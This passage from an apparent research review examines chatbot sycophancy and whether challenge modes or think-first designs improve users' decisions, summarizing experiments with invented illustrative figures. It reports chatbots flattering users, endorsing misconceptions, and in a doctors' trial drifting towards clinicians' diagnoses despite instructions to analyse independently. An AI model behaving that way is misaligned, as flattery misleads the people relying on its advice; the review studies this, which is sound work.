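Both experiments found that a more agreeable chatbot leaves people closer to their original view. With Conlon and Schwardmann's extra instruction, the chatbot left people 0.18 standard deviations closer to that view than the ordinary chatbot did. The results seem to conflict mainly because the experiments used different comparison groups.

Cheng and colleagues compared an endorsing chatbot with a disapproving one. They did not include a group without a chatbot or a group with a neutral one. They say participants often took neutral responses as approval. In the real-conflict experiment, the endorsing chatbot approved of users about as often as leading commercial products do, so the result estimates the effect of talking to a typical chatbot instead of one that disapproves of the user.

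Cheng and colleagues' results don't show whether an endorsing chatbot makes people more or less willing to make amends than they would be without a chatbot. Suppose willingness averages 4.5 after endorsement and 5 after disapproval. The endorsing chatbot raised willingness if the average without a chatbot would have been 4.3, but lowered it if that average would have been 4.8.

Research on politics shows a similar pattern. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary models did not affect political attitudes, but models told to be sycophantic or the opposite sometimes did.

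The decisions also differ. In most of the 30 tasks, people had little reason to defend their leaning, and the chatbot had a description of the whole problem, so it could mention a tax bracket or a risk that the person had missed. In a quarrel, people have their self-respect to defend and are most likely to miss the other person's side. The chatbot has only one person's account, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, endorsing replies were less likely than disapproving ones to bring up the other person's perspective. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm when a decision touches on people's identity or ego.

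An agreeable chatbot can also do harm when a question has a right answer. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 people a classic puzzle in which they have to discover a hidden rule. People solve it by looking for examples that would prove their guess wrong, so a chatbot that offers only examples that fit the guess is of little use. Conlon and Schwardmann read the results as evidence that AI can strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation. Naveed and Fain summarize an experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help also made it harder for people to correct misconceptions in a technical task.

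Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices, though with little money at stake. Cheng and colleagues mostly recorded beliefs and intentions about relationships that matter a great deal to people. Someone who feels more in the right may still apologise once she has calmed down, and an experiment that ends with the conversation can't detect this.

Ruth's decision involves both kinds of question. An agreeable chatbot might encourage her and still mention the tax on her raise, which would improve her budget. But when she calls her manager a bully, the chatbot has heard only her side. If it simply agrees, she may leave her job over a dispute that one conversation could have settled.

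### Whether people want agreement

The two studies' findings on what users like also seem to conflict. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though that difference was only marginally significant.

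Here too, the results differ mostly because the studies compared different things. Cheng and colleagues tested whether people prefer approval to disapproval, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether they want more agreement than a normal chatbot already provides. Naveed and Fain's experiment covers both comparisons. In it, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of their versions of GPT-5.4-mini. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy-first version below the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. The two versions instructed to be more agreeable scored no better than the ordinary one. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed small differences, but it suggests that the appeal of agreement levels off at about the amount chatbots already provide.

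The approval ratings did not predict what people did. People changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between the versions. In a separate experiment, 198 people used the chatbots to get feedback on emails they had written, and the final emails were of similar quality whichever version they used. The accuracy-first version did seem to make people less sure of their opinions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary version. This drop would be an improvement if they had been too sure before.

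Whether people prefer agreement also depends on the question and on who is asked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that when a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 23 points. In the dataset with the smallest overall preference for agreement, whose annotators came from five countries, the less agreeable reply to such claims was preferred by 2 points. A company that relied on votes like those in Chatbot Arena would reward agreement in the conversations where Cheng and colleagues found it most worrying.

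Getting used to agreement may harm people beyond a single decision. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. Sycophantic chatbots reliably made people feel understood, and this affected how they approached their close relationships. The paper suggests that such effortless understanding can lead people to judge friends and family by a higher standard. Ruth could then lose the advice of her sister, who knows their mother and Ruth's temper.

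Market pressure does not seem to be making chatbots more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 54 other models. All of them raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance showed no significant upward trend after 2024. Developers can also reduce sycophancy. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, after the company trained it on examples of personal guidance. Anthropic measured sycophancy with a classifier, so its figures don't show whether users made better decisions.

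It is also unclear why people disliked Naveed and Fain's accuracy-first version. It was instructed to be respectful, but it may still have sounded colder than the others. If people disliked its tone, a developer could keep the disagreement and improve the wording. If they disliked the disagreement itself, they may accept it only from a chatbot they have asked to disagree.

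## Does it help if users can ask to be challenged?

Ruth could get a chatbot to disagree with her by switching on a challenge mode before she asks about Bristol, or by typing "tell me why this is a bad idea". This helps only if being challenged improves people's decisions and the people who would benefit ask for it.

### Four ways to challenge a decision

Suppose Ruth has told the chatbot about her mother, is still leaning towards Bristol, and believes she will be £2,000 a year better off there. The chatbot could challenge her in at least four ways.

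| Form of challenge | What the chatbot might tell Ruth |
|---|---|
| Correcting a factual error | "You left out tax. After tax and the higher rent, you would be £240 a year worse off." |
| Questioning an assumption | "You're assuming your manager will still be there next year. Do you know that?" |
| Arguing the opposite case | "Stay in Leeds. Your mother is ill, the move would cost you money, and about one firm in ten like this fails within a year." |
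| Presenting both sides | "Bristol gets you away from your manager. Leeds keeps you near your mother and leaves you £240 better off." |

A correction helps only if the chatbot is right. Questioning an assumption takes less knowledge. If Ruth can find out whether the manager will stay, the chatbot doesn't need to know, but she has to do the work of finding out.

When a chatbot argues the opposite case, its advice depends on where the user starts. If Ruth had been leaning towards Leeds, the chatbot in the same mode would have told her to take the job. Presenting both sides avoids this problem but can make a settled question look open. For example, it could make leaving out tax look like a matter of judgement, as moving away from her mother is, when it is a mistake.

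Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, propose more strategies for a chatbot that disputes another AI system's explanations. One is to change a fact and see whether the conclusion changes too. For Ruth, the equivalent would be "Would you still go if your manager left next month?" The researchers haven't tested whether any of these strategies improve decisions.

A challenge can also talk people out of good decisions. Suppose a decision has two options, one of which is better. A share *q* of people lean towards the better option, and a challenge makes a share *s* of them switch away from it. Of those who lean towards the worse option, a share *t* switch to the better one. The challenge improves accuracy only if

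*t* / *s* > *q* / (1 − *q*)

Suppose 700 of 1,000 people lean the right way. A chatbot that argues the opposite case changes the minds of 40% of those who are wrong and 20% of those who are right. It gains 120 good decisions and loses 140, even though people who were wrong were twice as likely to change their minds. If a chatbot that corrects errors also changes the minds of 40% of those who are wrong, but only 5% of those who are right, it gains 120 and loses 35. (These figures are invented.)

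### Assigned and sincere dissent

Groups have long used *devil's advocates*, people assigned to argue against the prevailing view so that the group doesn't agree too quickly. According to the research summarised in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), assigned advocates can improve discussions and decisions, but dissent is most powerful when it comes from someone who believes it. People playing the role may argue weakly for a position they don't hold, and may worry that the group will reject them.

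Sincere disagreement is also evidence in itself. Suppose 30% of plans like Ruth's are bad, and a friend objects to 80% of the bad plans she hears and 20% of the good ones. If the friend objects to Ruth's plan, the chance that it is bad rises from 30% to 63%, before Ruth considers the friend's reasons. An advocate who objects to every plan tells Ruth nothing by objecting, so the chance stays at 30% unless the advocate's arguments change it.

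A chatbot in challenge mode is more like the assigned advocate. It has no standing in the group to lose, and Chiang and colleagues hope that a language model can offer genuine opposing views. But if its instructions are to object whatever the user thinks, its objection is no more informative than the advocate's. Ruth can only judge the arguments, and a fluent model can argue plausibly against a good plan.

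In one experiment, groups predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They had predictions from an AI system that was right 66% of the time. A chatbot running on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, argued against either the system's prediction or the majority view in the group. It either asked questions only at the start or took part throughout the discussion.

Groups relied on the system more appropriately when the chatbot argued against the system's predictions throughout, but challenging the majority made no significant difference. The improvement came mainly from cases like those in the system's training data. The researchers had left Black defendants with few previous offences out of that data, and the system was right about them only 48% of the time. The chatbot therefore helped least in the cases where groups had most reason to doubt the system.

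The groups that argued with this chatbot performed best, but their members rated their own performance and teamwork lowest.

Groups are sometimes more satisfied when a chatbot disagrees with them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, studied 48 people in 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they could decide whether the junior got a bonus. When GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight messages, satisfaction with the discussion rose from 5.10 to 5.55 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Juniors gained the most, perhaps because they no longer had to raise every objection themselves. But the tasks, such as choosing an employee to promote, had no agreed correct answer, so we can't tell whether the groups chose better.

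A second experiment, with 96 people in 24 groups, was designed to protect juniors further by letting them send objections privately to the chatbot, which reworded them and posted them as its own (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*). Juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. One possible reason is that sincere objections looked assigned, so the group had less reason to take them seriously.

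Someone deciding alone has no majority to resist, so these results may not apply to Ruth. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) tested challenges on individuals. They asked 45 design students to improve a website where residents report problems such as potholes. After a first draft, one group reviewed their work without help, another followed written steps for thinking about who might object, and a third heard such objections from an AI agent with a deliberately adversarial tone.

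Students reported reconsidering more and made more improvements with either the written steps or the agent than with reviewing alone. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from the questions, which a user could get from a checklist. Students also generated and discarded more ideas with the agent than with the written steps. But more changes don't necessarily make a better website, and the groups were small.

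### Acting on a challenge

A challenge makes a difference only if people act on it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Three groups used different versions of GPT-4o, and a fourth had no chatbot. One version affirmed users' views, one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one pointed out flaws in their reasoning. Users had 12 conversations about things they were doing or considering that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

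People found the affirming version more helpful than the other two and were more inclined to act on its advice. Its users also felt more certain of their views than users of the challenging version. The lower certainty may have been an improvement, since the researchers chose situations where uncritical approval could do harm. But if users are less inclined to follow the challenging chatbot, some of its good objections will have no effect. The three versions did not differ in their effects on emotional well-being.

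### Correcting beliefs known to be wrong

The strongest evidence that a chatbot can change mistaken beliefs comes from *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers showed people ten common misconceptions about investing, such as ones about predicting markets or spreading risk, without saying they were wrong. Participants rated their agreement with each from −100 to 100 and explained why they found their highest-rated statement convincing. A version of GPT-4o then tried to correct that belief, using reasons the researchers had collected from finance professors.

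In the first study, which had 239 participants after exclusions, belief in the misconception fell by about 30 points more than belief in a neutral statement that participants also discussed with a chatbot. The change persisted at least ten days later among those who returned. On average, participants ended up near zero, unsure of the misconception but not rejecting it.

The second study randomly assigned 785 people to four groups.

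| What participants did | Change in belief compared with the control group | Share who moved at least 5 points further towards their original view |
|---|---|---|
| Defined financial terms (control) | – | 10.8% |
| Wrote down their reasons for the belief | No clear change | About 20% |
| Discussed it with a chatbot not told to correct them | No clear change | 27.6% |
| Discussed it with a chatbot told to correct them | 49 points lower | About 8% |

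The chatbot that corrected the misconception greatly reduced belief in it. The chatbot that only discussed the misconception was no better on average than doing nothing relevant, as the control group did, and it strengthened the belief in clearly more people. The share of people whose belief strengthened also differed between the correcting chatbot and the control group, but that difference could be chance.

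Some of the 49 points may come from the study's design. Ross and colleagues excluded people who sent fewer than three relevant messages, but only in the correcting group. That and other exclusions left 144 of the 189 people (76%) in the correcting group, compared with at least 95% of each other group. If the 45 people they dropped had changed no more than the control group, the effect would be about 37 points. Also, only the correcting group had a conversation of several turns with the chatbot, so the chatbot's instruction to correct people may not explain the whole difference between the two chatbots.

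In Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, Eric So suggests that off-the-shelf chatbots correct people less because they are often sycophantic. The paper offers another explanation. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly about the misconceptions, it agreed with several of them on average, and its answers sometimes switched between agreement and disagreement. A model can't reliably correct a belief if it doesn't reliably recognise that the belief is wrong. The correcting version could also use the professors' reasons, but a user who types "challenge me" doesn't give the chatbot any reasons.

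The researchers also already knew that every belief they targeted was wrong. A challenge mode for general use has to work out which of Ruth's beliefs are mistaken, and they didn't test whether a chatbot with the same persuasive instructions would talk people out of correct beliefs. Greubel and colleagues' fund experiment suggests that it could, since a chatbot told to promote the worse fund led many more people to choose it.

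The MIT team measured what people said they believed, not what they invested in. Participants rated the statement again right after a chatbot had argued against it, so some may have given the answer they thought was expected. A lower rating is encouraging, but it doesn't show that anyone invested their savings better.

A third study tested whether the chatbot should adjust its arguments to the user's financial knowledge. Matched arguments reduced belief by 54 points, about 29 points more than arguments pitched too low. Arguments pitched too high did not differ clearly from matched ones.

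These results are less certain than they look. Arguments counted as pitched too low only if they were aimed at least three levels below the person's rating of their own knowledge, so this group could include only people who rated themselves as reasonably knowledgeable. The first study had found that such people changed their beliefs less anyway. The analysis also kept only 44% of the people assigned to matched arguments, compared with 71% and 80% in the other groups.

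### Who should turn it on?

Even if challenging users works, a developer has to decide whether to challenge everyone or only those who ask. One argument for letting users choose is that the decision is theirs, so they should also choose what kind of help they get with it. Ruth, for example, may have already argued about Bristol with three friends and now want only a budget.

People's needs also differ. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) reports that LGBTQ+ users held strong views for and against agreeable chatbots. One user called them "too pro-me". A non-binary transgender participant turned to a chatbot because affirmation was hard to find elsewhere and looking for it could be disheartening. Challenging this person's identity would not correct a mistake. But *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who no longer knew which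 replies to believe, because ChatGPT would validate any position.

Tolerance for extra effort varies with the person and the decision. Someone might welcome twenty minutes of objections before moving her pension but not before choosing a restaurant. If she can't turn the objections off, she may stop reading them or use a different chatbot.

Users can already ask a chatbot for objections during a conversation, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini let them save standing instructions. Some chatbots also offer a choice of personality or style, but this may change the tone more than the substance. A blunt chatbot can still agree with Ruth when she has forgotten tax. An instruction about substance can help. When Naveed and Fain told GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement, it accepted users' assumptions less than half as often.

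The main objection to relying on user control is that the people who most need a challenge may not ask for one, because they don't know they have made a mistake. A participant in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of beginners solving problems with chatbots, expected that "if I'm wrong, the [chatbot] should correct me". Someone who believes this would see no need for a challenge mode.

Some evidence suggests that people prefer not to be challenged. In another experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people had short conversations about a personal situation with the affirming, neutral and challenging versions, unlabelled and in random order. When they chose which one to continue with, 54.6% picked the affirming version. Based on the paper's significance test, the other two versions got about 25% and 20%, but we can't tell which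 got which.

People who chose the affirming version were more likely to say it understood them best, while people who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Both groups were about equally likely to cite useful advice as a reason for their choice.

The researchers conclude that offering different styles is unlikely to be enough. They may be right, but everyone in the experiment had a choice, so it can't show whether having one changes behaviour. People also chose a companion for the rest of the conversation, which is different from asking for one round of objections before a decision. And the researchers didn't test whether those who preferred affirmation had more to gain from a challenge.

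Conlon and Schwardmann found more encouraging signs in how people use chatbots generally. Before each decision, they asked participants whether they would rather talk to a chatbot about that task or a later one. Participants did not ask for the chatbot more often on tasks where it pushed people further towards their original leaning. They asked for it more often when a task was complex or had a correct answer, and less often when it involved a moral question. But participants were choosing whether to use a chatbot for a task, so this doesn't show who would ask for one that challenges them.

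Users could also control what the chatbot challenges. Han and Martelaro's agent let students mark parts of their design as settled and others as open to more pressure. This could make objections easier to accept, but Ruth might mark the job offer as settled even though it is the part she most needs to question.

A developer could instead turn the challenge mode on by default and let users turn it off. People who don't think about the setting would then be challenged. Users would have a real choice only if the off switch were easy to find. The default would also expose more people to bad challenges, so the developer would first have to show that the mode improves decisions.

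### Separating the challenge from the people who choose it

If a company adds a challenge mode and finds that people who use it make better decisions, this may only be because careful people are more likely to turn it on. To find out whether the mode itself helps, a trial should randomise whether users are challenged, whether they are offered the mode and whether it is on by default.

In the following invented example, people fall into three groups.

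| What the person would do | Share of people | Right without the challenge | Right with the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn it on if offered | 20% | 80% | 82% |
| Leave the setting as it is | 50% | 60% | 68% |
| Turn it off if it is on | 30% | 50% | 62% |

The people most willing to ask to be challenged benefit least from it, because most of them already make good decisions. Researchers can't tell which group each person belongs to, but they can randomly assign people to four versions of the chatbot.

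| Version of the chatbot | People who get the challenge | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|
| No challenge mode | 0% | 61.0% |
| Challenge always on | 100% | 69.0% |
| Off by default, with an offer to turn it on | 20% | 61.4% |
| On by default, with an option to turn it off | 70% | 65.4% |

Challenging everyone adds 8 percentage points (second version versus first). Offering the challenge adds only 0.4 points (third versus first), and changing the default adds another 4 (fourth versus third).

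A company that had only the third version might compare users who turned the challenge on with those who didn't. It would find that 82% of the first group and about 56% of the second chose correctly. It might then conclude that the challenge produced a gain of 26 points, when the real gain for those who turned it on is 2 points.

Researchers can calculate that gain as in the Sichuan hospital experiment, by dividing the 0.4-point effect of the offer by the 20% who accepted it. But a trial would need more than 200,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting so small an effect, compared with about 550 in each group to detect the effect of the challenge itself.

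Researchers could learn more by asking all participants beforehand whether they want to be challenged. Conlon and Schwardmann used a similar method, acting on one of the participant's choices for a random 1% of people so that everyone had a reason to answer honestly. A challenge trial could do the same and randomly assign everyone else to be challenged or not. It could then compare the effect of being challenged on people who wanted it with the effect on people who didn't. This is the most direct way to find out whether the people who need to be challenged are the ones who avoid it. Being asked might make people more receptive to objections, so some participants should be assigned a version without being asked.

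The trial should test one form of challenge at a time and include both people who initially lean towards the right choice and people who lean towards the wrong one. Participants should record their leaning before they see the chatbot's reply, so that researchers can count how many people the challenge moves from the right choice to the wrong one. Researchers should also follow up everyone they assigned, including people who leave when the chatbot starts to argue. If they analyse only those who stay, the challenge could look more effective than it is.

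## Should people think before the chatbot gives its advice?

In a trial of a challenge mode, Ruth would write down which way she is leaning before she reads the chatbot's reply. Writing this down may itself affect what she decides. If she has already noted that she dislikes her manager and worries about her mother, she is more likely to notice if the chatbot discusses only the manager.

Cognitive forcing uses this effect deliberately. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and planned pauses to stop people from acting on their first impression. With AI advice, that first impression is often that the system is usually right, so people follow the advice without examining the specific answer.

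A chatbot could interrupt Ruth in several ways. It could ask for her decision and her reasons before it shows any advice. It could make her wait, in the hope that she thinks about the question in the meantime. It could show its advice only if she clicks a button. Or it could recommend nothing and comment on her reasoning instead. (The arguments without a stated answer that Bo and colleagues tested are a milder version of this.)

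### Why the order might matter

People's judgements tend to stay close to the first figure or opinion they see, an effect called *anchoring*. If Ruth reads that she will be £2,000 better off, she may look for reasons why that is right instead of doing the sum herself. But her own first answer can anchor her too. Once she has written "I should go to Bristol", she may defend that choice even against good advice to stay.

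Thinking first also gives Ruth an answer of her own to compare with the chatbot's. As an invented example, suppose that on yes-or-no questions she is right 60% of the time and the chatbot 80%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they agree on 56, and the shared answer is right on 48 of those, or 86%. They disagree on 44, where the chatbot is right 32 times and Ruth 12 times. If she can't check any answers, she should still follow the chatbot when they disagree. If she can check some, she knows to start with those 44, because they contain 12 of the chatbot's 20 mistakes.

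This works only if the chatbot's answer is independent of Ruth's. Suppose she tells it her answer first, and it switches to hers in half the cases where it would have disagreed. They then agree on 78 questions, but the shared answer is right on only 54 of them, or 69%. Ruth will feel more reassured, even though their agreement is now weaker evidence that the answer is right.

### The original experiment

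Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the advice, and it identified the right ingredient to replace in 75% of the meals. After exclusions, 199 people remained.

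Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately, with or without a confidence figure. Others had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The researchers first analysed these three forcing designs together, then compared them with one another and found no significant differences.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
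|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong. But people with no AI did much better still on those meals, so forcing undid less than half of the damage from the AI's wrong advice. When the researchers scored the whole decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

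Forcing also made no difference to accuracy across all the meals, so it must have led people to miss some right answers when the AI was correct, which is the same problem that general warnings have. The averages in the table imply that people removed the right ingredient in about 67% of those cases with forcing and 72% without. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, forcing would have lowered accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points. These are rough estimates from rounded figures.

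Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Participants rated the forcing designs significantly more complex, at 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64. They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use the system again, though both differences could be due to chance. The better evidence for the trade-off is that people who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when the advice was wrong.

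The researchers also measured *need for cognition*, or how much a person enjoys thinking hard. They conclude that forcing mainly helps people who score high on it. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who got the whole decision right rose from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers, though the smaller rise could be chance. But when people only had to find the ingredient to remove, low scorers gained nearly as much (from 9% to 26%) as high scorers (from 8% to 29%). Forcing may therefore get most people to think, with those who enjoy it less stopping sooner.

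Making people think first doesn't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three designs meant to force people to think failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. They failed most clearly among people with low need for cognition, who tend not to enjoy effortful thinking.

### Later work with language models

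The simulated AI gave one short suggestion per meal, whereas a chatbot can influence the whole course of someone's reasoning. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) studied a longer decision. Its 393 participants imagined they were city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted, in return for the city dropping its lawsuits. They were given seven documents of varying reliability and had 10 or 30 minutes to decide and write an essay justifying their choice. They could use a chatbot running on GPT-4o for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it.

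When people had 10 minutes, they wrote better essays if they had the chatbot from the start, averaging 3.80 points with early access and 3.49 with continuous access, compared with 2.75 with no chatbot. But with 30 minutes, people who started on their own tended to write better essays. Those who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than those who never had it. People who got it only at the end made about as many arguments as those without it, but their arguments were less one-sided.

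The essays earned points for valid arguments, references and comments on the reliability of sources, so a high score shows good reasoning but not necessarily a good choice. Participants had to keep working until the time ran out, whereas someone at home with 30 minutes to spare might think for five and then open the chatbot. People's ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups, so they might not notice which order worked better for them.

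A chatbot can also ask questions after it has produced a plan or draft. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people plans and drafts written by GPT-4o, some of which contained deliberate errors. Before judging them, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

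Overreliance was lowest with the questions about assumptions and highest with the what-if questions. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Participants nevertheless found the what-if questions more helpful.

Even the advantage of the questions about assumptions is uncertain. In a second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, this group was less accurate than the control group. That analysis also reverses which tasks were hardest, so its results may have the wrong sign. The researchers assigned people to the groups in rotation, but only 45 people finished in this group, compared with 60 in the control group. If less patient people dropped out, the questions would look more effective than they were.

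### Seventy doctors, before and after

The most direct test of whether people should think before or after getting the chatbot's advice is a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the doctors listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Other doctors scored the answers out of 19 without knowing who had written them.

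In one group, 27 doctors pasted the case into a customised version of GPT-4 and read its analysis before answering. In the other, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary resources such as Google or medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the chatbot, and could revise those answers. In both groups, the chatbot could produce a summary comparing its view with the doctor's.

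| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then consulted the AI | 82% |
| Doctors who consulted the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% or 90% (the paper gives both) |

Both groups did better than doctors without AI. Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 3 points higher overall than those who answered first, but the difference was not significant (interval from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher), and the researchers had designed the trial to detect a gap of 10 points. For the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, consulting the AI first was better by 8.9 points (interval 1.1 to 16). This was one of several secondary comparisons, so it needs confirming, but nothing in the trial suggests that doctors made better decisions by thinking first.

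The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI's answers, so some of their improvement could have come from looking at the case again. That seems unlikely to explain all of it, since their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in only 12.

Answering first could have put the doctors at a disadvantage because they may have stuck to their own diagnoses, or because those diagnoses may have influenced the chatbot's answers. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view, but it apparently didn't always do so. In a sample of cases, the chatbot's own list included all three diagnoses from a doctor working on the same case 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. Everett and colleagues relate this to sycophancy. A doctor could avoid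 influencing the chatbot by thinking first but giving it only the case, but the trial didn't properly test that.

Another likely reason is that the AI was much better at these cases than the doctors. When the AI is usually right, anchoring on its answer does little harm on average. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, a trial on kidney disease, the gap was even wider. GPT-5 alone included the right diagnosis among its top three in 77.1% of cases, compared with 37.2% for clinicians without AI and 57.5% for clinicians with it. Clinicians rarely abandoned a correct first answer because of the AI, but they gained only about half of the improvement it could have given them.

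These results come from experts reading complete written cases. A patient describing her own symptoms usually knows less medicine than a doctor, so the argument for hearing the AI first is stronger for her. But she might leave out things she knows about herself, so she also has more reason to think first about what to tell it.

### Helping people reason without recommending

A chatbot can also leave out the recommendation. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants running on GPT-4o. RecommendAI suggested which funds to buy or sell. ExtendAI asked the user to write a plan with reasons, then returned the text with comments, such as a warning that two of the funds overlapped.

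The 21 participants, most of them experienced investors, managed a pretend portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old and used both assistants in random order.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the decision | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Average number of countries added to the portfolio | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Said it gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Found it helpful | 71% | 81% |
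| Felt confident in their decision | 86% | 67% |
| Felt satisfied after seeing the result | 43% | 67% |

The researchers conclude that ExtendAI led to slightly better decisions because the portfolios became more diversified, which lowers risk. The evidence for this is very weak. The number of countries added varied so much between people that a difference of 0.7 countries means little with 21 participants, and RecommendAI did slightly better at spreading money across industries. Satisfaction depended on share prices that the researchers had made up, so it is a poor measure of how good the decisions were.

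The effect on time was much clearer. People took twice as long with ExtendAI, including more than eight minutes writing their plan. Even so, 10 of the 21 participants preferred it, many because they wanted to think for themselves. The other 11 preferred RecommendAI. People with less interest in investing might be less evenly divided.

The interviews also show that people can become attached to their first view. People who were still making up their minds got more from ExtendAI than those who had worked out a full plan. One participant said that by then "you just want to believe in your belief". Another had been looking for sentences that confirmed his strategy. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that advice should come late enough not to replace people's thinking, but while they are still willing to listen. They also cite an experiment with airline pilots, in which support throughout the decision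 led to less overreliance than recommendations did.

### When the delay is worth it

Thinking first costs time, just as checking a source does. If it improves the chance of a good decision by *g*, a bad decision loses *L* and the time costs *k*, the delay is worth it if

*g*·*L* > *k*

ExtendAI took about nine minutes longer than RecommendAI. At £20 an hour, that costs Ruth £3. For a decision where a mistake would cost £500, thinking first covers that £3 if it improves her chance of getting it right by 0.6 percentage points. For a £5 mistake, the improvement would need to be 60 points, so she should just ask the chatbot.

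High stakes alone don't justify asking people to answer first, because *g* can be zero or negative. The doctors' decisions were serious, and answering first didn't improve them. In an emergency, the chatbot should give urgent advice before it asks for the user's reasoning or asks clarifying questions.

Delaying the chatbot's advice is most likely to help when the decision isn't urgent and depends on things the user knows but the chatbot doesn't. It may also help people who have to explain their decision to others, since Zhi and colleagues found that people remembered more when they had worked without the chatbot.

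Some parts of Ruth's decision about moving meet these conditions. She gains little by estimating her take-home pay before she asks the chatbot, because a tax calculator can work it out. But she should think first about what she would miss in Leeds and what she wants to get away from. Listing those things without choosing a city would give her less of a position to defend, though none of these experiments tested that. If she already leans towards one city, she shouldn't tell the chatbot until it has given its advice.

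## How can a measure be tested by what happens to users?

Nobody seems to have tested whether people make better decisions with conditional advice, which explains how a missing fact would change the recommendation. A developer could try four kinds of test.

| Kind of test | Who makes the decision | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring the chatbot's answers | Nobody | Whether the advice is right | Everything the user does |
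| Simulated users | Another language model | Whether the measure works as intended in a conversation | Mistakes that only people make |
| Experiments with set tasks | People, about an invented situation | Whether more people choose correctly | How people act when the problem is their own |
| Field trials with follow-up | People, about their own lives | Whether choices and consequences change | Often, which choice was right |

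Scored answers and simulated users are popular because they are quick and need no participants, but they are a good basis for judging a measure only if they predict what people will do.

### Exam scores

The Oxford medical trial shows that exam scores can be poor predictors of what happens to users. The team tested the models on the trial's ten scenarios and on 236 questions from MedQA, a standard test made from medical licensing exams. The questions mentioned the same conditions as the scenarios, so readers can compare a model's score on gallstone questions, for example, with how people using that model did on the gallstone scenario.

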